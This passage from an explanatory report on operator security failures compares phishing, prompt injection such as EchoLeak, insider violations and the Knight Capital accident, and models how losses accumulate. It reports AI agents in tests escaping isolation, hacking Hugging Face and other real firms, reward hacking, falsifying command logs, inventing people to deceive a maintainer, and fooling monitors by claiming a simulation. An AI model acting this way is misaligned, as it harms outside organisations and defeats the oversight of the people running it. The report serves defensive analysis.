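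Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy, and that rate was about the same with or without training. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's compulsory annual security course did not do noticeably better.

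This is partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw a training page, more than half of visits lasted less than ten seconds, and under a quarter of the users completed the material. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. So the trial is good evidence against this way of delivering training, but weaker evidence against training that people complete. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which found no benefit from similar training and some sign of harm.

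The trial counted clicks, but a real attacker usually needs the victim to do more, such as type a password into a fake page. The hospital had also set its email filters to let the simulated messages through. The percentages therefore describe how people react to messages that reach them, and overstate how often a real attack would succeed.

Verizon's 2026 figures cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, from a period Verizon gives as November 2024 to October 2025. A "human element" was present in 62% of them, up slightly from 60% a year earlier. That category is broader than deception. Social engineering as a pattern accounted for about one breach in six.

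Attackers most often got in through software flaws, which began 31% of the breaches where Verizon could identify a starting point. Phishing began 16%, and pretexting, in which the attacker builds a false relationship or scenario, began 6%. Better email habits would not have prevented the attacks that began with software flaws. People may also be easier to deceive by voice or text message than by email, since the median success rate of simulated attacks was 40% higher.

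Verizon sorts attackers' methods into seven broad categories, including malware, hacking and social attacks, but none is specific to prompt injection. An investigator could reasonably classify an attack like EchoLeak as hacking, because it exploits software, or as a social attack, because it works through a plausible message. Breach statistics based on these categories therefore can't show how common prompt injection has become.

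### How the number of attempts changes the risk

In the first month of the UC San Diego trial, 9.7% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing link. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. Most of these people had resisted some of the messages, but an attacker may need only one success.

The calculation for an agent that occasionally breaks a ban on deletions works here too. If each message has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

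1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57

or 57%. The closeness to the trial's 56% is partly luck, because the messages varied greatly and some people are more easily deceived than others.

If an agent resists 99% of prompt injections, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If developers raise the agent's resistance to 99.9%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about the same chance.

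These percentages are invented, and real attempts aren't independent. The true risk could be lower, because an agent that rejects one wording may reject every close variation, or higher, because an attacker can learn from each failure. A success rate in a developer's system card, which reports how a model performed in tests, is therefore hard to interpret unless the card states how many attempts each attacker had and whether they could adapt. One attempt with a fixed list of old attacks is a much easier test for an agent to pass than a hundred attempts by someone who can see the results.

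### Social engineering for machines

People often explain prompt injection as social engineering for machines, and the two kinds of attack do look similar. The EchoLeak email to Copilot resembled ordinary office correspondence, as did the email to Arup's employee. Both attacks also included a reason to keep quiet. The false finance chief said that the transactions were confidential, and the EchoLeak email included an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance. Both operators were doing their normal jobs, the employee making payments for head office and Copilot answering a question from the mailbox.

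The comparison also helps correct some engineers' expectation that a patch will end the problem. Companies have never found a way to make employees impossible to deceive, so they design payment procedures on the assumption that some employees will be deceived.

But the two kinds of operator fail for different reasons. Arup's employee knew whose instructions to follow, so the fraudsters had to trick him into believing that theirs came from his finance chief. Copilot had no reliable rule that only its user could give it instructions, so an outsider could direct it through the EchoLeak email without pretending to be someone else. Teaching an agent to recognise impostors would therefore solve only part of the problem.

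Attackers can also rehearse more easily against an agent. Someone who sends an employee a hundred strange requests will probably make them suspicious, and the employee may warn others. An agent that starts each task afresh doesn't remember earlier attempts unless its developers give it a memory. An attacker may also be able to buy access to the same product and practise on it without the intended victim seeing the failures.

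Testing an email on their own account first helps attackers because customers often use identical copies of a model, so an email that works there may work in many other accounts. By contrast, the most effective message in the UC San Diego trial fooled fewer than a third of the people who received it. Identical copies also help defenders. Microsoft could fix Copilot for all its customers at once, while no company can correct a mistaken belief in thousands of employees overnight.

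An employee with doubts can also ask a colleague. The Arup employee had doubts and could have phoned London, but he didn't do so in time. An agent usually has no colleague to ask, though this depends more on the product's design than on the model. Developers can have an agent check with its user before an unusual step, and Claude Code already stops to ask questions about some tasks. The check has to reach the user through a channel that the injected text can't control. If Copilot had been responsible for reporting suspicious emails, the message that changed its answer might also have suppressed the report.

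*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* instead treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which text from an untrusted source gains the user's authority. This describes EchoLeak better than either social engineering or SQL injection does, because Copilot was a confused deputy that used the employee's access for an outsider. This view also directs attention to why a stranger's email could trigger the use of that access, rather than to whether the model was fooled.

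### Limiting what a deceived operator can do

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends that designers plan for attackers to succeed in deceiving it. He suggests assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use, which designers can do without predicting how the attacker will word a message. This assumption gives designers another reason not to let agents that read strangers' emails use payment systems.

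He also quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Copilot could summarise an outsider's email but could not open internal files while doing so, because the outsider had no right to see them. The EchoLeak email might still have influenced the summary, but Copilot would have had no confidential documents to leak.

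Under this rule, an employee could no longer ask Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with the internal budget. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails out of Copilot's answers in some situations, and they accept that this makes the assistant less useful. Many companies buy such an assistant because it combines sources, so they will be reluctant to apply the rule everywhere.

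*Authorization Architectures* suggests a finer control that decides on each action separately. The system would keep one record of who gave the agent authority and another of where the text in its context came from. A payment the user requested could go ahead, but one that first appeared in a stranger's email could not use the user's permission. But a model blends everything it reads, and nobody can reliably work out afterwards which sentence led to which action. A cautious system would therefore have to treat everything the agent does after reading the email as possibly influenced by it, which would bring back much of the inconvenience.

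Limits of this kind protect people and programs too. If Arup had required a second employee to confirm each large transfer by phoning headquarters, the quality of the fake video would have mattered much less. A MOVEit customer that deleted files soon after delivery would have had fewer for Cl0p to steal, even before anyone knew about the defect.

EchoLeak also shows why limits need testing. Microsoft had restricted which outside sites Copilot's answers could contact, but the attack went through one of Microsoft's own approved services, which passed the request on. The advantage of such a limit is that engineers can find the gap, close it and check that the same request now fails, whereas they can't check every possible wording of a malicious email.

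Limiting what an agent can do is least useful when the harmful action is part of its job. An agent that may pay suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice can still pay a false invoice for $9,000. A lower limit would reduce the loss but also block genuine invoices. The payment system could instead check the invoice against a purchase order and bank account that the company recorded earlier and the agent cannot change. The attacker would then have to falsify those records as well as deceive the agent.

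Detection remains valuable because it gives defenders a warning. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early if someone is watching the logs. He advises companies to be wary of products that promise to stop prompt injection altogether. He says a task may not suit a language model if the company can't accept the risk that remains after limiting the agent's access.

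## Going past the limits that were set

An operator can also cause a security failure when it has its facts right and nobody has deceived it, for example by deliberately breaking a rule, which Reason called a *violation*. People skip a procedure because everyone else does, or because they can't finish the job otherwise. Reason put sabotage, where the person wants to cause harm, in a separate category.

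A violation is especially hard to prevent when the person has legitimate access, a risk that security staff call an *insider threat*. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, had built up unauthorised positions worth about €50 billion. The bank lost €4.9 billion closing them. Kerviel had entered fictitious trades to make his bets look balanced, and he knew from an earlier job at the bank how its controls worked. The controls produced dozens of alerts, but staff accepted his explanations. Kerviel said his superiors had tolerated the trading while it made money. A French court convicted him in 2010.

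Conventional software doesn't break rules in this sense. When a version mismatch stopped GitLab's backup job, the job did not try another way to make the copy. A programmer can write a tool that searches for a way in, such as a password guesser, but the tool tries only the methods in its code.

When an AI agent is blocked, the refusal is added to its context like any other result, and the model may try another route. The PocketOS agent, for example, hit a credential mismatch and looked for a different credential. Users want some of this persistence, since an agent that gave up at the first missing file would be of little use. But an error message rarely indicates whether the obstacle is a fault to work around or a limit to respect.

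### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test in a closed network and switched off the usual safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages.

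Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The dates below come mainly from a technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Tried during training to reach the internet through Artifactory, and succeeded by 26 May | An internal team noticed some of this, but the activity continued |
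| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and closed that route |
| 7–10 July | Reached the internet by another route and found Hugging Face users' credentials in public view | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
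| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI recognised its agents' probable role, told Hugging Face, and disclosed it publicly the next day |

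The agents obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder.

That connection came from the stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

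### Who could have stopped it

Isolation was the first control to fail. It depended on a shared service that could reach the internet, so an agent that took over the service could get out. Many agents also used the same Artifactory credential. After the July outage, OpenAI removed that credential and fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents could still reach Artifactory. They found another way out within about a day of the restart.

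The clearest chance to stop the agents was on 27 June. Staff investigating the alert saw that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and get into the network, but still advised that the run could continue. Because the test was about hacking, hostile-looking activity didn't necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong. OpenAI's staff therefore already had a possible innocent explanation for the alert, whereas Kerviel had to invent explanations for his.

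Whoever approved the restart on 7 July had stronger evidence, because responders had just found that agents had taken over a central service. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. There had also been a warning on 26 May, when agents in a training run outside ExploitGym used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

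Hugging Face might have limited the damage if it had reacted sooner. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Luck probably helped too. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They think an outside process shut them down. So the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

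The agents could also have stopped themselves. About 700 of them took part, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it classed the email as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human and only three to six that considered it, though they may have missed some cases because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records.

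OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it suggests the evidence was available in time.

### Reward hacking

The agents were looking for a way to pass their test. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task as its designers meant. Developers commonly train a model by having a grader score its attempts and then making the high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if cheating earns a high score, the model becomes more likely to cheat.

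OpenAI found this in the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to access it and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site did not allow, so it gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. Both agents earned a reward. OpenAI also found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common as training went on.

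ExploitGym then gave the agents some tasks with no known honest solution. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the secret answers. But the agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that check worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

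Some agents also falsified the records of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs, mostly obvious small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says that no such attempt affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Either way, investigators should prefer logs that the agent could not alter.

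The agents usually reasoned about fooling the automated grader and hardly ever about hiding from people. Kerviel, by contrast, had to deceive the colleagues who checked his trades.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

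In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The behaviour had gone undetected since 25 July because nobody was monitoring what the agents did as they worked. Once AISI discovered the problem, it stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

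AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need telling. A human tester would have understood that a simulated exercise doesn't permit inventing people to deceive a stranger, so it is reasonable to say that the agents went past a limit, although nobody had written it down.

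In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks this encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

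The models' task was to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. The prompt told them that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. It also set no limits on where they could look. The three cases went differently:

- **Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it. In one run it deleted a user's account.
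- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. It broke into other organisations' systems nearby, then stopped when it recognised a real company.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a case that the review had missed, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked outside systems in January. That agent had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four.

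The same outside company had built all four tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes a problem with how AI companies buy and supervise their tests. It also mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and that researchers had accused OpenAI's agents of using at least ten undisclosed sites.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the first two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make a pattern more plausible, but they all come from tests, and mostly from organisations that were looking for such cases.

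### A new insider or a badly run test

These cases resemble insider crime in some ways. The agents used access that their organisations had given them, and some continued after writing that their actions were out of bounds. Anthropic has also seen agents covertly change code and help users commit fraud, though only in simulations. But insiders usually want something for themselves, and investigators found no sign that the agents had any goal beyond completing their tasks or helping other agents with theirs. The agents were also ordinary intruders at Hugging Face, since they were insiders only at the organisations testing them.

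The alternative explanation is that the tests were badly set up. The developers had chosen hacking tasks, switched off safeguards and left routes to the internet open. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because it had told the models that the internet was out of reach. Anthropic's follow-up post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blamed both operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its July account relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

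Poor configuration let the agents reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why only some models attacked them. Anthropic later put several models through 150 runs of a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The scenario was the same, so the difference must come largely from the models. Mythos 5 also tried to break out of its test environment in about 60% of runs on ordinary coding tasks, so the behaviour isn't confined to hacking exercises.

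Training seems to be part of the cause. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face case, none of eight released models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs.

The software and instructions around a model also affect its behaviour. OpenAI tested how readily a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, first with the sparse instructions OpenAI uses for research and then with the software and standing instructions from its products. In preliminary experiments, the product set-up could reduce the behaviour more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions OpenAI examined from the incident.

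This is strong evidence against assuming that the same model would behave equally badly in a product. It doesn't show that the product is safe, because "can" describes a favourable result and OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards. A hundredfold reduction may also leave a lot of bad behaviour when a company runs many agents. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part.

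Newer models appear to do better, but not consistently. On the ordinary coding tasks where Mythos 5 often tried to break out, Opus 5 tried to in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But when Anthropic replayed the unreleased research model's run from the point where it turned to its target's neighbours, Opus 5 held back less often than the original model had. Anthropic is also cautious about applying simulation results to real systems.

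### What an agent can know

A court looks at what a person saw, said and hid to decide whether they knowingly broke a rule. Investigators can judge the same question for an AI agent using its written reasoning, its answers to later questions, and replays in which they change the evidence it sees.

Some of the OpenAI agents come closest to knowingly breaking a rule. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. People give the same two excuses when they break rules with good intentions. The agent's message doesn't prove that it understood the rule as a person would, but it had the relevant information in its context and went ahead anyway.

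Opus 4.7, by contrast, seemed to know that the company was real but not that the attack was unauthorised. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation, but when asked who had given permission, it always said that nobody had. In replays, evidence that the business was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access involved only reading. The model had apparently never considered whether it had permission, but the answer affected what it did.

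Mythos 5 is the hardest case. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated and treated almost everything afterwards as part of the simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% in the original run.

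A sincere but mistaken belief would be a reasonable excuse if the model had acted because of it. Anthropic tested this by adding signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route in every replay only when the output included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

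*Recklessness*, one of Anthropic's terms, fits this better than knowledge. The model had reason to suspect that it could harm strangers, and it continued without checking. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity and found some signs of them, but considers that evidence weak.

The simulation problem also limits what safety tests can prove. In Anthropic's simulation of the case, models took severely harmful actions only when they had described the situation as fake in some way, which it was. A test can't easily show whether such a model would hold back if the victims were real, and in the real case Mythos 5 did not hold back.

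### Whether the answer changes the control

What an agent knows makes little difference to whether permissions stop it. If Artifactory had been unable to reach the internet, the agents could not have used it to attack Hugging Face, whether they thought the attack was wrong, permitted or imaginary. The fact that an agent may search for another route matters more. Closing the path that caused one failure may stop a script from repeating it, but the agents found a different path after the July outage.

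Controls that work through text depend more on what the agent knows than other controls do. A clear statement of which systems are off limits takes little effort to write, and Opus 4.7 responded well to one. But the effect of such text can fade quickly. A reminder of the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

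Developers can also give an agent an acceptable way to fail. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Such a command is promising for an agent that breaks rules because it can't finish its job, though it wouldn't have stopped Kerviel, who wanted the trades themselves. Checking beforehand that the job is possible would also help prevent rule-breaking by such an agent.

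Reading an agent's reasoning can help or hinder a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads both reasoning and actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true too. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, the monitor flagged about half. But with the unreleased research model, the same monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when shown the actions alone.

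## How quickly damage accumulates

Once an operator begins to do harm, it usually continues until someone or something stops it. The loss therefore depends on how fast the operator acts as well as on what it does. A rough model is:

loss ≈ harmful actions per minute × loss per action × exposure time in minutes

*Exposure time* is the time from the first harmful action until the operator stops. During that time someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. The table compares three operators that each run for ten minutes and lose $50 with every harmful action.

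| Operator | Assumed rate | Harmful actions in ten minutes | Loss | Time to lose $250 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person | One every two minutes | 5 | $250 | 10 minutes |
| AI agent | One every five seconds | 120 | $6,000 | 25 seconds |
| Conventional software | 1,000 a second | 600,000 | $30 million | 0.005 seconds |

The figures are invented, but the last column shows how an operator's speed limits which controls can work. A colleague might well stop a person within ten minutes. Someone would have to watch an agent constantly to stop it within 25 seconds. Nobody can react in five thousandths of a second, so a fast program needs an automatic stop.

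The rate in the model counts only harmful actions, which may be a small share of an operator's actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply that never came. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

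### When one action is enough

The model assumes that every harmful action adds a similar loss, but the operator's speed hardly matters if a single action can destroy everything. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database with one request. At GitLab, the engineer noticed the mistake within a second or two, but most of the data was already gone. In such cases, the loss depends on the action's *reach*, meaning the systems, records or money it can affect, and on whether anyone can reverse it.

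Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, include both factors in a formula they adapted from the one banks use for bad loans. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its reach. They define severity as

magnitude × (1 − ψ)

where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of noticing a mistaken payment in time and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting the money back. Then ψ is 0.4, and the company can expect to lose 60% of the payment. Perfect detection would reduce that only to 50%. If the harm is a leaked file, the chance of repair is zero, so faster detection may prevent further leaks but can't undo the first.

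Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, although an approval checkpoint sometimes can. However, they also ran a simulation in which reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined. At a million customer sessions a year, about 660 irreversible catastrophes still got through. The inputs were illustrative, but the result shows that a control which usually works may not be enough when a task is done very often.

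Whether an action is reversible can depend on the system that carries it out. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours, which gives customers time to notice a mistaken deletion and cancel it, so the damage again depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed.

Multiplying the factors' averages can also understate the loss, because the factors may get worse together. A single attack might make an agent misbehave, widen its access and suppress the logs that would reveal the misbehavior. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, multiplying the separate averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775.

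### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, explains how this happened.

The software, called SMARS, received customers' orders and divided each into smaller orders for the exchanges. The fault developed over nine years:

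1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012, a technician installed an update on seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. The update reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. On 1 August, customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code. Without the counter, it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders were complete.

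From 212 small customer orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions.

That is an average of almost 1,500 trades a second and a loss of about $115 per trade, or about $10 million a minute. The rates varied as more servers became involved during the incident, and the final loss depended on later share prices.

Staff noticed the problem early in the 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly identify the cause. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect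 a faulty system. Staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing what was wrong, though this would have interrupted genuine customer orders.

Knight also had a chance to prevent the loss entirely. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

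AI agents can similarly overlook warnings. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the crucial error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. The errors typically occurred 18% of the way through, so the agents based much of their later work on them. These figures exclude successful runs, in which agents may have used such evidence to recover. An AI model did the classification, and the researchers had not yet compared its judgements with those of human coders.

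*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) estimates how much money Knight might have saved with better oversight. It separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm. A company can reduce the second even if the system fails just as often. The paper puts the expected loss at about $74 million if Knight had required human approval for unusual orders and had a switch that halted trading within five minutes. This estimate assumes, among other things, a 15% chance that the failure would still have caused harm. The simple model gives a loss of about $51 million if the system had stopped after exactly five minutes, still a very large loss for one missed server.

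### The market access rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. It requires controls that are reasonably designed to block two kinds of order before they reach the market:

- **Orders beyond a financial limit.** The broker sets a maximum amount of credit or capital in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and its systems must reject orders that would exceed it.
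- **Orders that look like mistakes.** Its systems must reject orders whose price or size is outside set limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

A broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. If the broker's system rejects an order, exposure time doesn't matter because the order never takes effect.

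Knight checked for mistaken orders before they reached SMARS, so its checks covered the 212 customer orders, which were correct, but not the millions of orders that SMARS then created. The SEC said that Knight needed a control immediately before orders left for the market, such as comparing what entered SMARS with what came out.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but nothing automatically blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

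The firm instead relied on people watching a screen. The monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it sent no automatic alerts. It didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advised other brokers to consider whether their controls were adequate. It listed a way to halt a system that behaves abnormally among the lessons.

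The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the accident but didn't prevent it. In its compliance review, Knight listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send mistaken orders.

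A mistake below the limit still gets through, as it does with a cap on invoice payments. Limits suit an operator like SMARS, which did its damage through millions of small actions, but they are less useful if the first permitted action can do all the harm.

### The chance of at least one harmful action

The loss model describes what happens after harm begins. The chance that it begins at all depends on how many steps an operator takes. The *per-step hazard*, h, is the probability that the next step is harmful, given that none of the earlier ones was. If steps are independent and h is always the same, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

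1 − (1 − h)^T

The earlier calculations about an agent that sometimes breaks a ban on deletions, and about repeated phishing emails, were examples of this formula. With a hazard of one in a thousand, it gives:

| Steps | Chance of at least one harmful action | Expected number of harmful actions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |

The chance of harm grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of steps. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but incorrectly write that doubling the number of steps raises the chance "super-linearly" when h is small. If the chance over T steps is p, the chance over 2T steps is 2p − p², which is always less than double. Nagaraj and Lee are right that an agent becomes more likely to do harm the longer it works without review.

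Real steps are rarely independent. When the risk is concentrated in some tasks, fewer tasks involve harm, but those that do contain more harmful actions on average. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are completely safe and the other half have a hazard of 0.002 per step. The average hazard is still 0.001, but the chance of any harm over 1,000 steps falls from 63% to 43%. The expected number of harmful actions is still one per 1,000 steps, but they all occur in the risky tasks, which average two each.

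Conventional software is an extreme case because its actions vary so little. At Knight, the eighth server, which lacked the update, mishandled every new order it received, while the seven updated servers handled theirs correctly until technicians removed the update. The formula is therefore a poor approximation for a program whose steps all share one defect. It works better for agents and people, whose actions vary more.

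Researchers disagree about how an agent's hazard (its risk of failing at a given moment if it hasn't failed already) changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that a constant hazard might explain why agents fail more often at longer tasks. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord later concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

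That paper argues that comparing tasks of different lengths can't establish such a decline, because the tasks also differ in other ways. In the example of the agent with safe and risky tasks, most of the tasks still free of harm after 1,000 steps are safe ones. The average hazard among the remaining tasks has therefore fallen from 0.001 to about 0.00024, even though no individual task has become safer. These studies also measured failure to complete a task, which often harms nobody, so their rates aren't direct estimates of the hazard of a security failure.

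The risk of some security failures can rise as a conversation gets longer. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied what happens when a user gives a safety rule early and returns to the task much later. In one example, a user tells an agent to get approval before deleting any email. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to continue cleaning the inbox, and the agent deletes emails without asking.

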